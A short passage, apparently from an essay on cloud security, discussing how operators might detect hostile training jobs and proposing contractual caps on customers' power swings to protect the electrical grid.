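A more basic problem in a public cloud is that customers may run almost anything, while software that recognises permitted work needs a list of it. Alexakis and colleagues suggest that customers declare training jobs in advance, which would make undeclared training suspicious, but an attacker could declare his too. Kimpson treated all training as forbidden, so the test did not involve telling a hostile training job from an honest one. In both papers, a hostile training job is the hardest attack to recognise.

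An operator could limit power swings without judging customers' intentions. A rental contract could cap how much a customer's total power may vary in the frequency range that matters to the grid, much as utilities do for whole data centres. The operator would measure this variation with meters the customer cannot change, and smooth or retime any job that exceeds the limit. Honest customers with inefficient jobs would lose some speed. An attacker with many false accounts could stay under the limit on each one, so the operator would also have to look for accounts whose power rises and falls together.
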